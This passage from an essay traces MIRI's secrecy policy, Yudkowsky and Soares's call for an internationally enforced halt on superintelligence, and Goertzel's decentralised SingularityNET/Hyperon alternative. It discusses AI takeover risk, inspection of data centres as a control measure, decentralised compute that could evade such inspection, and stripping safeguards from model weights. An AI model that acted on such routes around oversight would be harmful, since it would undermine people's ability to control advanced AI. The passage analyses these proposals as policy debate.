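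Soares compared these thoughts to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. The comparison partly undermines his case because, as Soares wrote, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. An outsider who might have done the same with MIRI's work would now have much less to read.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. A commercial motive is therefore unlikely, though money affected the timing. He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, and that it now had fewer financial worries.

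MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on its secret research, and MIRI quoted Soares's verdict that the new directions it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI had published too little of the work for outsiders to judge whether their criticism would have helped it succeed or led MIRI to end it sooner.

By May 2022 MIRI was sharing more of its thinking again. In the comments on *Six Dimensions*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained that its staff were less confident about the best way forward and thought candid public discussion was more likely to help, though he did not say that publishing had become safe. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to write because they were no longer focusing on alignment research.

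### From a careful team to a halt

The failure left MIRI with little reason to want a careful team to win. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said the main obstacle was technical. Even if a handful of leading projects cooperated, they would have no way to prevent somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later. He thought even a handful of major governments could not prevent it unless they were willing to start nuclear wars.

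In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built by any group with methods remotely like today's would kill everyone. They called for an international halt. MIRI's researchers have since worked on how governments could monitor advanced AI development and enforce limits on it, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build a superintelligence safely.

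Supporters of a halt reject the Institute's old plan because secrecy cannot make an AGI's builders competent, even if it can keep the AGI away from careless ones. A small team of well-meaning experts who don't know how to control a superintelligence would be as dangerous as anyone else. Supporters also reject open development because it would allow many more groups to make the fatal mistake. Under a halt, governments would have to stop secret projects and discourage people from publishing methods that make it easier to build a superintelligence.

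A halt would still need some openness, because countries would not trust each other to comply unless inspectors could see their large computing centres. Hibbard had also proposed inspectors in 2003, so that governments could control what goals people gave their machines. Yudkowsky now wanted much stricter regulation, because he and Soares thought nobody yet knew how to give a superintelligence any goal reliably.

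### Goertzel's decentralised alternative

Goertzel replied to the book in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He thought halting development was nearly impossible, and that fear would either drive it underground, where the least scrupulous people would do it, or leave a small elite in control. He argued that AGI would be less likely to have the narrow goals Yudkowsky feared if thousands or millions of people helped to develop and govern it. He called this kind of development "technically safer", for much the same reasons that open-source software is often safer.

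This is a good answer to the danger that a company or an army will choose selfish goals, but a less convincing one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who feared that an AGI would acquire goals nobody had chosen. People could vote for a kind machine without knowing how to make one. Goertzel pointed out that training already influences how today's language models behave, which suggests that people can teach values to machines. He also argued that greater intelligence tends to bring broader compassion, as it has in mammals, though mammals evolved under conditions that an AGI would not share.

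By then Goertzel wanted more than published code. He had spent several years developing SingularityNET, a platform for running AI on many people's computers without a central owner. The abstract for his SoCal Linux Expo talk, *The Path to Robust deAGI*, describes a system with community-owned computers, shared governance, and digital tokens to help coordinate its parts. The system is meant to keep any single company or state from capturing AGI. It would also give people access to computers on which to run an AGI, which published code alone would not.

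Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) restated his position in response to proposals from two leading AI companies. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development, with ways to verify that every laboratory had stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to stay in the lead and develop defences faster than threats. Goertzel objected that a pause is enforceable only if AGI needs huge, easily identified data centres. He expected his own system, Hyperon, to run on networks of ordinary computers, so inspectors would have no obvious place to look.

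If Goertzel is right about the hardware, a halt will be much harder to enforce. But a malicious group could also run an AGI more easily, and supporters of a halt could reasonably treat Hyperon as one more project to stop before it succeeds. If he is wrong, inspectors could concentrate on the large data centres, and his network might lack the computing power to compete.

Goertzel acknowledged that he has a personal stake in the debate. He was promoting open-source AGI years before SingularityNET existed, so the business cannot explain his basic preference for openness. There is no clear way to tell how much the business influenced his choice of a blockchain network over simpler ways of sharing code and computers.

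He was also more cautious about openness than he had been in 2016. He wrote that decentralisation is not automatically safe, and that whoever holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards. He considered his network safer than both a closed corporate or military project and an uncoordinated "free-for-all" of open-weight models. He promised that the second part of the essay would present a technique to make decentralised AI networks hard for adversaries to fork. In 2012 he and Pitt had accepted that they could not stop others from forking their code.
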